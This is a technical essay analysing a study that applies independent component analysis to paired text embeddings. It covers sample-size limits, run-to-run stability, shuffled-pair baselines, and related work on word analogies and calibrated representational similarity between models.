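ICA needs at least as many embeddings as components, and the user must choose the number of components in advance. This choice matters more than it does for PCA. *Independent Component Analysis for Unraveling the Complexity of Cancer Omics Datasets* points out that changing the number of independent components changes all of them, whereas computing more principal components leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

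Myntti and colleagues tried 32, 64 and 128 components, as well as the numbers of principal components needed to explain 50 and 90 percent of the variance. The peaks were clearest at 32 and 64. With more components, the peaks disappeared or FastICA failed to converge, even with the iteration limit raised from scikit-learn's default of 200 to 10,000. They attributed these problems to small and homogeneous datasets.

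Theoretical work supports the part about size. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) studied nearly the same situation as the idealised translations, in which one direction has values of +1 or −1, plus some noise, and the others are Gaussian. They proved that in d dimensions, FastICA needs on the order of d⁴ samples to recover that direction in a single step from a random start. Doubling the number of components therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by 16.

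The d⁴ result describes how the sample requirement grows, not an exact threshold. For 32 components, d⁴ is about a million, while the largest datasets in Myntti and colleagues' study have 10,000 embeddings. But real data can need fewer samples. Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA made progress on small patches of photographs with 2d² samples, which would be 2,048 for 32 components, 8,192 for 64 and 32,768 for 128. If text behaved the same way, 10,000 embeddings would be enough for 32 or 64 components but not for 128, which is about where the peaks disappeared. The match may be a coincidence, since nobody has measured the requirement for text embeddings.

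By the same standard, the smallest datasets have far too few embeddings even for 32 components. RTE3, which pairs statements with contradictions, has 180 per language, and the summarisation dataset SummEval has 160. *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003) warns that overlearning from too few samples produces spurious components that consist of a single spike. In data whitened to d components, the squared distance of a text from the centre is d on average. A typical text therefore has a value of √d on an axis pointing straight at it, which alone adds d²/n to the average fourth power over n texts. With 160 texts, this is 6.4 for 32 components and 102 for 128, compared with a total of 3 for a Gaussian variable. The log cosh function reduces the influence of such outliers, but a search for non-Gaussian directions may still find individual texts instead of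 a property that separates the two sides.

Using more components also lowers the Gini coefficient, because the total then includes more small differences. In the idealised example with r = 0.99, the coefficient falls from 0.33 with 32 components to 0.20 with 64 and 0.11 with 128. The language component would still stand out in a bar chart, though, so this effect doesn't explain why the peaks vanished.

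Using too few components can also be a problem. *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis* (Kairov, Cantini and colleagues, 2017) tested between 2 and 100 components on 37 tumour gene-expression datasets. With too few, known biological signals were hard to detect. With more, the average component became less stable, but the ten most stable components hardly changed. In the largest breast cancer dataset, a signal for cell proliferation remained clearly identifiable in one component even when 100 were used, while an immune signal matched several more specific components once about 30 or more were used. A strong signal can therefore survive a large number of components, so the missing language peaks are more likely due to a shortage of data than to the number of components itself.

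Kairov and colleagues set the number of components at the point where many of them start to become unstable, a rule that doesn't depend on which signal the researcher hopes to find. Myntti and colleagues chose the number that gave the clearest peaks. That is reasonable for comparing models under the same conditions, but it makes a clear peak at 32 components weak evidence that 32 is the right number for describing the embeddings.

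### Do repeated runs find the same peak?

FastICA starts from random values, so Myntti and colleagues checked whether the starting point affects the result. They took four models with a sustained peak (LaBSE, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, bge-m3 and multilingual-e5-large) and fitted ICA eight times for each of the ten Tatoeba languages, without prompts.

The Gini coefficient was very stable across the eight runs. In 39 of the 40 combinations of model and language, its standard deviation was at most 1 percent of its mean. The exception, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on Finnish, was just above that limit.

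They then took the component with the largest paired difference in each run and compared these components' weights, the numbers by which ICA multiplies the embedding dimensions to compute a component. They measured similarity by absolute correlation, as Li and colleagues had for whole sets of components. The weights were strongly correlated in all ten languages for LaBSE and multilingual-e5-large, in nine for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and in seven for bge-m3.

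Even in the four remaining cases, most runs agreed. For bge-m3 on Ukrainian, six of the eight runs found the same peak and the other two shared a different one. This may be because two components had almost equal differences, so a small change in the fit affected which was larger. Such a swap would barely change the Gini coefficient, which for bge-m3 was stable in all ten languages, including the three where the peak varied between runs. A stable Gini coefficient therefore doesn't guarantee that every run found the same direction.

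The agreement is still impressive, because a random start could lead to any of 32 components. However, the test covers only variation from the starting point. Li and colleagues list two other sources, noise and too few observations, and refitting the same texts from a new starting point reveals little about either. Kairov and colleagues distinguish a component's stability over repeated runs from its reproducibility in independent datasets. Splitting the Tatoeba sentences in half and fitting ICA to each half would test reproducibility.

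The data also make a stable result more likely, because Tatoeba has thousands of sentences per language pair and a strong contrast between its two sides. Myntti and colleagues didn't run the test on RTE3 or SummEval, where the risk of spurious components is greatest.

### Which words lie at each end of the peak

A stable peak could still encode something other than language. To check, Myntti and colleagues embedded the 10,000 most common words of each language and looked for those with the highest and lowest values on the peak component. For translation tasks, they combined the English and non-English lists.

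For llama-embed-nemotron-8b on English and Finnish, all ten words at one end were English, including *quotations*, *perhaps* and *remember*. All ten at the other end were Finnish, including *suomennos* ("Finnish translation") and *voisitteko* ("could you"). For gte-multilingual-base on English and French, one end had *American*, *USA* and *speaking*, and the other had *J'aime*, *c'était* and *Notre-Dame*. The fit used no language labels or lists of single words, so this is good evidence that the peaks separate the languages.

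The words also suggest that the component doesn't encode only language, because if it did, all English words would have the same value. Seven of the ten Finnish words are second-person verb forms, such as "do you want" and "would you take", and several of the English words are about quoting or remembering. The component may partly encode how conversational a sentence is, or it may respond to single words differently than to sentences.

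The evidence is weaker for question answering. On ARCChallenge, a set of school science questions, the peak component of e5-mistral-7b-instruct had *rope*, *worm*, *needle* and *lightning* at one end and *education*, *opinions*, *justice* and *stakeholders* at the other. Myntti and colleagues interpret the first group as typical answers and the second as the educational and questioning language of the questions. Their interpretation of the first group is convincing, but *justice* and *stakeholders* are not obvious words for a science question. A contrast between concrete and abstract words would fit the list equally well. For RTE3 and SummEval, the words formed no clear category, and the quality of the lists varied considerably between models.

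### When one or two dimensions dominate

Myntti and colleagues also examined the weights of the peak component. In llama-embed-nemotron-8b, one embedding dimension had a much larger weight than the rest for English and Finnish, and two did for Japanese questions and answers. They infer that the model needs only one dimension to handle Finnish translation and two to handle Japanese questions and answers.

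The weights alone don't support this conclusion. Suppose the first dimension of an embedding is L + g and the second is g, where L is language and g is some aspect of content unrelated to language. To recover L, ICA subtracts the second dimension from the first. The two weights are equal in size, but the second dimension contains no information about language and only cancels g in the first. Brain researchers face the same problem when they extract a signal from many sensors. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* warns that sensors statistically independent of the signal can have significant weights, and proposes converting the weights into a model of how the signal affects each sensor.

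For ICA, that model is the mixing matrix, which scikit-learn returns with every fit. In the example, the matrix's column for L is (1, 0), which correctly identifies the first dimension as the only one that encodes language. If the dominant dimension in llama-embed-nemotron-8b also dominated the peak component's column, the evidence for a single Finnish dimension would be much stronger. Deleting that dimension and measuring how much the translation score fell would show whether the model's performance depends on it.

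## What shuffling the pairs removes and what it leaves

A peak shows that paired texts differ mostly in one component, but not whether this depends on pairing the texts correctly. Myntti and colleagues tested this by re-pairing the texts at random and recalculating the Gini coefficients. For English-Greek translation, the new coefficients no longer predicted which models scored well on the benchmark, and they concluded that ICA had captured something specific to each pair. But shuffling could also produce this result arithmetically, by changing the other 31 components while leaving the language component the same.

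### What re-pairing does to a single component

If a component has value a for a French text and b for its English partner, the average signed difference is the mean of b − a. This equals the mean of b minus the mean of a, so re-pairing the texts leaves it exactly the same, as it does for whole embeddings.

The spread of the differences does depend on the pairing:

Var(b − a) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b).

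Shuffling does not change the two variances, but the covariance, which measures how far partners rise and fall together, averages exactly zero over all possible re-pairings. If partners agreed closely before shuffling, their differences become much larger and more varied.

A single shuffle leaves some chance correlation between the new partners, typically about 1/√(N − 1) for N pairs. This is 0.014 for the 5,000 pairs in each Tatoeba dataset but 0.11 for the 80 pairs in SummEval. One shuffle is therefore enough for a large dataset, but a small dataset needs an average over many shuffles.

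The four texts from the earlier example, an English question and statement and their French translations, show both effects. Swapping the French partners gives:

| Pairing | Language differences | Sentence-type differences | Average absolute differences | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Swapped | 2, 2 | 2, −2 | 2 and 2 | 0 |

The average signed difference in sentence type is still zero, because 2 and −2 cancel. But the average absolute difference rises from 0 to 2, so the Gini coefficient drops from 0.5 to 0 even though the language component hasn't changed.

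Shuffling the pairs can't change the average absolute difference in any component that separates the two languages completely. If every English text has a higher value than every French one, all the differences are positive under any pairing, so the average absolute difference equals the average signed difference, which doesn't depend on the pairing. If the languages overlap, shuffling may change the average absolute difference, but can't reduce it below the size of the average signed difference.

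Shuffling also makes components more alike in how much partners differ. Every component has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so if the averages for the two languages are m and −m, the mean squared difference between random partners is 2 + 2m². Since |m| is at most 1, the root mean square difference is between 1.41 and 2 in every component of every model, whereas between true partners it can range from 0 to 2.

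### The idealised translations after shuffling

In the idealised model, with one language component and 31 content components, shuffling sets the correlation r between partners to 0. The difference in the language component stays at 2, the difference in each content component rises to 1.128, and the Gini coefficient becomes 2 / (2 + 31 × 1.128) − 1/32, or about 0.02.

| Correlation r between true partners | Gini coefficient, true pairs | Gini coefficient, shuffled pairs | Loss |
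|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.59 |

Shuffling the pairs gives every model the same coefficient, so the coefficient falls most for the models whose translations agreed best. The coefficients after shuffling also can't correlate with benchmark scores, because they don't vary across models.

Real coefficients won't all fall to 0.02, because real components aren't Gaussian. Suppose a component with variance 1 is zero for 98 percent of texts and has large positive or negative values for the rest. The average absolute difference between random partners is then only 0.28. If 16 of the 31 content components were like this, the shuffled coefficient would be 0.33. Shuffled coefficients can therefore vary between models just because the models' components have differently shaped distributions.

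### What happened on four datasets

Myntti and colleagues reused the ICA components from their main experiment and shuffled one side of each dataset just before the subtraction. Any change in the coefficients therefore comes from the pairing and not from a new ICA fit. They then correlated the shuffled coefficients with the models' benchmark scores, as they had done for true pairs:

| Dataset | Correlation with score, true pairs | Correlation with score, shuffled pairs |
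|---|---|---|
| Tatoeba, English-Greek | 0.904 | 0.218 |
| RTE3, English | 0.414 | 0.436 |
| ARCChallenge | 0.810 (0.840 with prompts) | Affected, but still significant |
| SummEval, with prompts | 0.428 | Heavily affected |

Shuffling the pairs lowered the Gini coefficients for both Tatoeba and RTE3, the contradiction dataset. On Tatoeba's English-Greek pairs, the coefficients fell most for the models that translate best, and the models ended up with similar coefficients. On RTE3, the coefficients fell by roughly similar amounts for all models.

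These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 25 models. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 0.96 for the true English-Greek pairs and from −0.21 to 0.57 for the shuffled ones, so that drop is far too large to be chance. For RTE3, both intervals run from just above 0 to about 0.7. Shuffling may not have affected the RTE3 correlation, but the data can't rule out a sizeable change. The shuffled correlations for English-Greek (0.218) and RTE3 (0.436) aren't clearly different either. Translation and contradiction differ clearly only for the true pairs.

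English also had the weakest correlation of the RTE3 languages before shuffling. With true pairs and no prompts, the correlation for French was 0.706, so shuffling the French pairs would be a stronger test.

The evidence from SummEval is weaker still. Myntti and colleagues infer that models encode summarisation nonlinearly and in a pair-specific way on average. But the correlation for true pairs was barely significant with prompts and only 0.178 without them, so there was little correlation for shuffling to remove.

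### Two explanations for the translation result

Myntti and colleagues conclude that ICA mainly captures a pair-specific signal in translation and a dataset-level signal in contradiction. They suggest that a good translation model arranges sentences the same way in both languages, so the differences between partners line up with one ICA direction and produce a peak. Shuffling breaks this alignment and destroys the peak. In RTE3, where the two sides don't share an arrangement, the peak is weaker even before shuffling, and shuffling has less effect. A general separation between the two sides can still help on RTE3, because models score higher when they place contradictory texts far apart.

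Their results for neighbourhood retention (the overlap between a text's nearest neighbours and its partner's) support this account. Retention depends on correct pairing, and it strongly predicts scores on Tatoeba but not on RTE3.

Alternatively, the language direction may be a dataset-level signal that survives shuffling, while the agreement in content between partners disappears. The difference vectors would stop lining up in this case too, because they would also contain differences between unrelated sentences. In the idealised model with r = 0.99, shuffling lowers the cosine between a typical difference vector and the language axis from 0.93 to 0.25, although every pair still differs by exactly 2 along that axis.

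Both explanations predict all the main English-Greek results: the coefficients fall and become more similar, the best models lose the most, and the correlation with benchmark scores largely disappears. The link with neighbourhood retention doesn't distinguish between them, since partners also share more neighbours when the model represents their content similarly.

Part of the disagreement is about what "ICA captures" means. Myntti and colleagues are right if it refers to the Gini coefficient, which depends heavily on correct pairing, but their own evidence counts against them if it refers to the peak component. Their word lists suggest that this component separates the languages, and they say that shuffling preserves the overall difference between English and the other language, which they describe as a global signal. If the peak encodes this difference, shuffling can't have removed it.

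### Evidence that the language direction survives

Researchers have repeatedly found language offsets without using translation pairs. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) subtracted each language's average vector from the vectors of its sentences, which made it considerably harder to identify a sentence's language and much easier to find its translation. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) explains the reasoning by treating a sentence's vector as the sum of a language part and a meaning part, and assuming that the language part is similar for all sentences in a language. Under that assumption, averaging unpaired sentences is enough to estimate the language part.

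In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on pooled embeddings and used activation statistics to find the units associated with particular languages. Suppressing those units improved search in collections that mix languages, especially for languages with distinct scripts.

Even methods that start from translation pairs may not need the pairing. In *SHIFT*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) estimated a vector for each language by averaging the differences between 533,000 English passages and their translations. The average of the signed differences equals the difference between the two averages, so shuffling the pairs would give the same vector.

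They then subtracted a scaled version of this vector from the documents in each language and searched mixed-language collections with English queries. The average ranking score (nDCG@20, where 1 is a perfect ranking) rose from 0.633 to 0.737 for multilingual-e5-large, but only from 0.758 to 0.765 for EmbeddingGemma.

This fits the bar charts from Myntti and colleagues, where the closely related multilingual-e5-large-instruct has a clear English-French peak and EmbeddingGemma does not. A large dataset-level offset in the E5 models and a small one in EmbeddingGemma would explain both results. The match is only suggestive, because the two E5 models differ and an improvement in search doesn't directly measure the size of an offset.

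The results also show that a large offset can be a problem when a collection mixes languages, because it gives documents in the query's language an unfair advantage. In bitext mining, all the candidates are in the same language, so none has this advantage over the others.

In *Steering beyond Language* (2026), Lin, Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they estimated language directions from both true and shuffled translations. They obtained text vectors from the generative model LLaMA-2-7B by prompting it to sum up each sentence in one word and taking the last token's hidden state. In 36 percent of their comparisons, the original sentence was closer to an unrelated sentence in the same language than to its own translation.

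To find the language directions, they took 1,500 groups of sentences, each containing the same sentence in 15 languages, and subtracted the group's average from every member. They kept the 14 directions in which these deviations varied most and removed them from the hidden states from the 17th layer onwards. They then repeated the procedure with shuffled groups. The table gives the resulting scores on three bitext mining benchmarks:

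| Directions removed | Tatoeba | FLORES | BUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.95 | 25.43 | 44.25 |
| Random directions | 12.20 | 24.92 | 43.13 |
| Estimated from the average of each language | 42.95 | 40.90 | 90.91 |
| Estimated from shuffled groups | 43.90 | 44.33 | 95.73 |
| Estimated from true translations | 47.85 | 49.39 | 97.13 |

Shuffled groups gave 89 percent of the improvement from true translations on Tatoeba, 79 percent on FLORES and 97 percent on BUCC. Most of the useful information about language therefore doesn't depend on the pairing.

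Correct pairing still helps because the shared content cancels in a true group, so the deviations mostly reflect language. In a shuffled group, the differences between languages are the same on average, but differences in content are mixed in, and some of the 14 directions may capture content instead. Lin and colleagues explain the remaining gap in the same way.

Their experiment shows that language directions can survive shuffling in the hidden states of a generative model. Finding out whether the peaks in Tatoeba survive in fine-tuned embedding models would require measuring them directly.

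### Measuring the peak and the other components separately

The simplest test is to report the height of the peak and the average height of the other components before and after shuffling. The procedure already calculates these numbers when computing the Gini coefficient, so the test needs no new embeddings or ICA fits.

A truly pair-specific peak would behave differently from a language peak. Suppose a dataset contains contradictions such as "The shop is open" and "The shop is closed", and one component is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negative ones. If half the pairs start with the affirmative statement and half with the negative one, neither side has a higher average, but true partners always differ by 2. After shuffling, half the new partners have the same value and half differ by 2, so the average falls to 1. Here is how this component compares with a language component when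 the other 31 components have a correlation of 0.99 between true partners:

| Measurement | Language peak | Affirmative-negative peak |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed difference in the peak | 2 | 0 |
| Height of the peak, true pairs | 2 | 2 |
| Height of the peak, shuffled pairs | 2 | 1 |
| Height of each other component, true pairs | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Height of each other component, shuffled pairs | 1.13 | 1.13 |
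| Gini coefficient, true pairs | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gini coefficient, shuffled pairs | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The Gini coefficient falls almost to zero in both cases, so it hardly distinguishes them. The peak height does distinguish them, because it stays at 2 for language but drops to 1 for the contradictions. The average signed difference separates them without any shuffling. If it is nearly as large as the average absolute difference, almost every pair differs in the same direction, and the peak reflects a dataset-level signal.

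Looking for a surviving peak in a bar chart would be less reliable, because the peak can almost disappear while the offset between the languages stays the same size. For example, if language accounts for only a quarter of the variance in its component, shuffling raises the height of that component from 1.0 to about 1.29 and the others from 0.11 to 1.13.

*The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a precedent for reporting the two parts separately. It compares image descriptions in different languages, using models that process both images and text. In InternVL3.5-14B, mismatched descriptions had an average cosine similarity of 0.65, and matched ones were only 0.18 higher. After Zheng and colleagues subtracted each language's average vector, the similarity of mismatched descriptions fell to almost zero,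 and the gap between matched and mismatched descriptions grew to 0.66. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap grew from 0.09 to 0.69. Because the paper reports both figures, readers can see that the original similarity of matched descriptions came mostly from something that mismatched ones shared.

RTE3 needs another control. The correlation that remains after shuffling doesn't depend on the pairing, but it may not come from the separation between statements and contradictions either. With only 180 embeddings, some components may be spurious, and their shapes affect the Gini coefficient under any pairing. One way to check is to split the 180 texts into two random groups, ignoring which side they came from, and pair them across the groups, which removes both the original pairing and the difference between the two sides. If the correlation stayed near 0.4, the separation between statements and contradictions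 couldn't explain it.

ARCChallenge has 1,874 embeddings, so this problem affects it less. Its remaining correlation after shuffling is better evidence of a dataset-level signal that varies with model quality, such as how clearly a model separates the wording of questions from that of answers.

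## Shuffled pairs as a baseline for offsets and similarity scores

In 2020, several years before Myntti and colleagues did the same with text embeddings, Fournier and colleagues shuffled pairs to test word vectors and settle a dispute about word analogies. Critics had found serious faults in the standard analogy test, but it was unclear whether word vectors failed to encode relations such as country and capital or the test was just bad at detecting them.

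### Why a correct analogy is weak evidence

For the question "a is to a* as b is to what?", the test looks for the word nearest to b + oₐ, where oₐ = a* − a is the offset of the first pair. Let b* be the right answer and o_b = b* − b the offset of the second pair. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the similarity between the result and the right answer is

(b + oₐ) · b* = b · b* + oₐ · o_b + oₐ · b.

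The term b · b* is the similarity within the pair, for example between *China* and *Beijing*. The test should measure oₐ · o_b, the agreement between the two offsets. The last term doesn't depend on the answer.

Fournier and colleagues calculated these terms for word2vec word vectors on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Within-pair similarity was large compared with the other terms, while the agreement between offsets was always positive but almost always smaller. Word vectors can therefore do well on the test mainly because the vectors for paired words, such as *Beijing* and *China*, are close together.

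Linzen (2016) had already made a similar objection in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*. If the nearest neighbour of b is usually b*, the test may give the right answer even when the offsets are inconsistent. Reversing the questions is a way to check for this. If the offsets from countries to capitals are consistent, so are the offsets from capitals to countries, so a test that really measures consistency should be equally accurate in both directions.

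The standard test also rules out a, a* and b as answers. With that rule, word2vec gets 69 percent of BATS's inflectional analogies (singular and plural nouns, for example) right. Without it, word2vec gets 10 percent right, because the nearest word is usually b itself. Fournier and colleagues show that, for vectors of length 1, b + oₐ is closer to b* than to b only if oₐ · o_b is greater than 1 − b · b*. The squared length of o_b is 2(1 − b · b*), so if the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must exceed 0.5. The average cosine for word2vec's inflectional relations is 0.295.

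### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

A cosine of 0.295 is too low for the arithmetic to work, but it could still reflect a real regularity. To find out, we need to know how parallel the offsets would be if the words were paired wrongly. Fournier and colleagues therefore defined two scores. The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of N word pairs:

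OCS = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ oᵢ · oⱼ,

where oᵢ is the offset of pair i divided by its length. The score is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and about 0 if their directions are unrelated.

The pairing consistency score (PCS) compares these cosines with those of shuffled pairs. The start words stay in place while the end words move to random new partners, never their true ones. This gives one shuffled set, and the procedure makes 50 of them:

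PCS = (1/50) × Σₛ AUC(sim(O), sim(O′ₛ)).

Here sim(O) is the collection of cosines between true offsets (1,225 cosines for 50 word pairs), and sim(O′ₛ) is the same for shuffled set s. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true offsets is higher than one from the shuffled offsets. A PCS of 0.5 means correct pairing makes no difference, and 1 means the two collections don't overlap.

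The word2vec results differ a lot between types of relation:

| Type of relation | Example | OCS, true pairs | OCS, permuted pairs | OCS, mismatched categories | PCS, true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | Singular and plural | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.147 | 0.851 |
| Derivational | Adjective and noun made from it | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.120 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | Country and capital | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.559 |
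| Lexicographic | Word and its opposite | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.093 | 0.539 |

Inflectional relations keep 38 percent of their concentration when the pairs are wrong, while encyclopedic relations keep 86 percent. Mismatched categories combine start words from one relation with end words from another of the same type, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs. For encyclopedic relations, the offsets of these meaningless pairs are more parallel than those of the true pairs. The concentration dropped to 0 only when both the start and end words were random.

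An invented example shows how this can happen with countries and capitals. Suppose *France* is at (0, 0), *China* at (0, 2), *Paris* at (10, 2) and *Beijing* at (10, 0). The true offsets, (10, 2) and (10, −2), are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.92. But adding China's offset to *France* gives (10, −2), which is closer to *Beijing* than to *Paris*. The wrong pairs, France with Beijing and China with Paris, have exactly parallel offsets. If the capitals were only 1 unit from the countries instead of 10, the cosine between the true offsets would be −0.6. The high cosine therefore comes only from the distance between the countries and the capitals.

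A high PCS doesn't mean that the common direction itself depends on the pairing, because shuffling can make offsets less parallel just by adding unrelated content to them, as in the idealised translations. Fournier and colleagues found that word2vec relations with greater within-pair similarity also had higher PCS. This isn't a flaw in the score, since a constant offset requires both a shared direction and close agreement in everything else, and shuffled pairs lack that agreement.

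The choice of test also changes which vectors look best. Numberbatch, a set of word vectors that draws on an external knowledge base, scores 36 percent on inflectional analogies, about half as high as word2vec, but its PCS is higher (0.924 against 0.851). Fournier and colleagues conclude that the standard test is faulty and that word vectors do encode linguistic regularities. Their conclusion is convincing for inflection, but the evidence is much weaker for encyclopedic relations, where PCS ranged from 0.513 to 0.674 across the six sets of vectors they tested.

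### Calibrating similarity between models

Shuffling is also useful when the two vectors in a pair come from different models and we can't subtract one from the other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. For evidence, they put images into a vision model and their captions into a language model, then measured how similarly the two models arranged the pairs.

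Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked how similar the arrangements would look if the images and captions didn't match. The answer depends on the measure, and a common one is neighbour overlap. For each pair, we list the k pairs with the nearest images according to the vision model and the k pairs with the nearest captions according to the language model, then compute the fraction that the lists share. After a random shuffle, each neighbour on one list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on the other, where n is the number of pairs. The expected overlap is therefore k/(n − 1), or 0.0098 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 pairs.

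Myntti and colleagues report neighbourhood retention for 10 neighbours. By chance, partners would share about 0.2 percent of their neighbours in a Tatoeba dataset and 13 percent in the much smaller SummEval. Within each dataset, this chance level is the same for all 25 models, so correcting for it wouldn't change their ranking. Shuffled Gini coefficients may differ between models, so correcting for them could change the ranking.

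Spectral measures, which use the full matrix of relations among the vectors, behave differently. The most common is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Given n pairs, it makes an n × n table for each model of the dot products between all its centred vectors, and the score is the cosine between the two tables. This score can be well above 0 even for unrelated models. Gröger and colleagues prove that for independent data with unit variances, the squared covariances between the two models' dimensions add up to d₁d₂/(n − 1) on average, where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of dimensions. For unrelated Gaussian vectors with d dimensions in both models, CKA is therefore roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 pairs, that is 0.11 for 128 dimensions, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096. Larger models usually have more dimensions, so they can look more alike for that reason alone.

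Searching over layers inflates the scores further. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 100.

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems with the same procedure. They shuffle the pairs at least 200 times, recalculate the reported score each time, and combine the results with the score for the true pairs. The threshold τ is the value at the 95th percentile of this combined list. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

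s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

After calibration, a raw CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.01 barely changes. If the score is the best match over all layers, the search is repeated for every shuffle, because calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't remove the inflation from picking the best match.

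### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
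| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Neighbour overlap increases with capability just as clearly after calibration, while the trends in the other measures shrink or vanish. Another test suggested that items have similar neighbours across models, but not similar distances to them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

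The evidence against wider convergence is less decisive. All 204 model pairs were significantly more similar than chance on the spectral measures too, so calibration removed much of the increase in similarity with capability, but not the similarity itself. A correlation of 0.45 is also more than a slight trend.

A follow-up by You, Jang and colleagues, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), questioned the contrast between local and global measures. It points out that neighbour overlap depends only on which items are related, whereas CKA also depends on how strongly they are related. The researchers wanted a global measure that ignores distances, so they chose the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. The fraction of links that two models' trees share was significant for all 204 pairs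 and generally rose with capability, even after calibration.

You et al. then gave less weight to shared neighbours and links whose distances differed between the models. Under a lenient rule, neighbour overlap kept 86 percent of its calibrated value and tree overlap kept 83 percent, but under a much stricter rule both kept only about 6 percent. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the items are.

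The spanning tree may be less global than it looks, though. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the models studied in that paper, these links made up about 88 percent of the links that two trees shared. The rank correlation of 0.968 between tree overlap and neighbour overlap in the September study is therefore unsurprising.

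Shi and colleagues also trace the disappearing CKA trend partly to the calibration. For the original LLaMA models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. They attribute this to searching over layers for the best match, because the chance level of that match rises with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses. When they instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its sign. It is therefore still an open question whether models converge globally.

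A score can also be far above chance and still be low. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of items searched for neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million. With k = 10 neighbours, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The chance level fell much faster, to less than one in a million, so the overlap was higher relative to chance than before, but more than 99 percent of the neighbours were different. When k grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues take this to mean that images and text share only coarse categories, while Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the denser collection, where the 10 nearest neighbours cover shorter distances.

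Text pairs raise the same issue. Ten neighbours are 0.2 percent of a Tatoeba dataset but more than 12 percent of SummEval, so neighbourhood retention measures fine detail in Tatoeba and broad grouping in SummEval.

### Random matching for syntax and meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, used random matching on the hidden states of a single generative model, DeepSeek-V3. They paired about 2,000 short English sentences with paraphrases and with "syntax twins", which have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" has the twin "A clever fox hid behind a bush".

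Acevedo and colleagues measure similarity by finding each sentence's nearest neighbour in one set and checking where that neighbour's counterpart ranks in the other set. If the sets are unrelated, the average rank is about half the number of sentences, which gives a score of 0. If the nearest neighbours are identical, the score is about 1. When they joined the hidden states of the last six tokens into one vector, the syntax twins scored above 0.7 at every layer. Shuffling the sentences lowered the score to about 0 at every layer.

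Comparing syntax twins with shuffled pairs rules out a similarity that would arise between any two sets of sentences. It doesn't prove that all of the similarity between twins is syntactic, because twins always have the same number of words and random partners often don't. Shuffling only among sentences of equal length would show how much of the similarity is due to length.

To test whether syntax is linearly encoded, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the hidden states of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. They then removed the part of each sentence's vector that lay along this average. As a control, they removed the part along the average for an unrelated sequence. The table shows the effects on a classifier that identifies the sequence and on a search for each sentence's paraphrase, with the best layer in each case:

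| Removed from each sentence | Sequence identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average for its own syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average for unrelated syntax | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Average of its own translations | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Average of an unrelated sentence's translations | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The unrelated averages had little effect here, so the damage from the correct ones is specific, but they had a larger effect on the similarity scores. Removing unrelated syntax also lowered the similarity between twins, especially in the middle layers when the vectors joined several tokens. In those layers, using no removal as the only baseline for the correct average would exaggerate how much of the effect is due to syntax.

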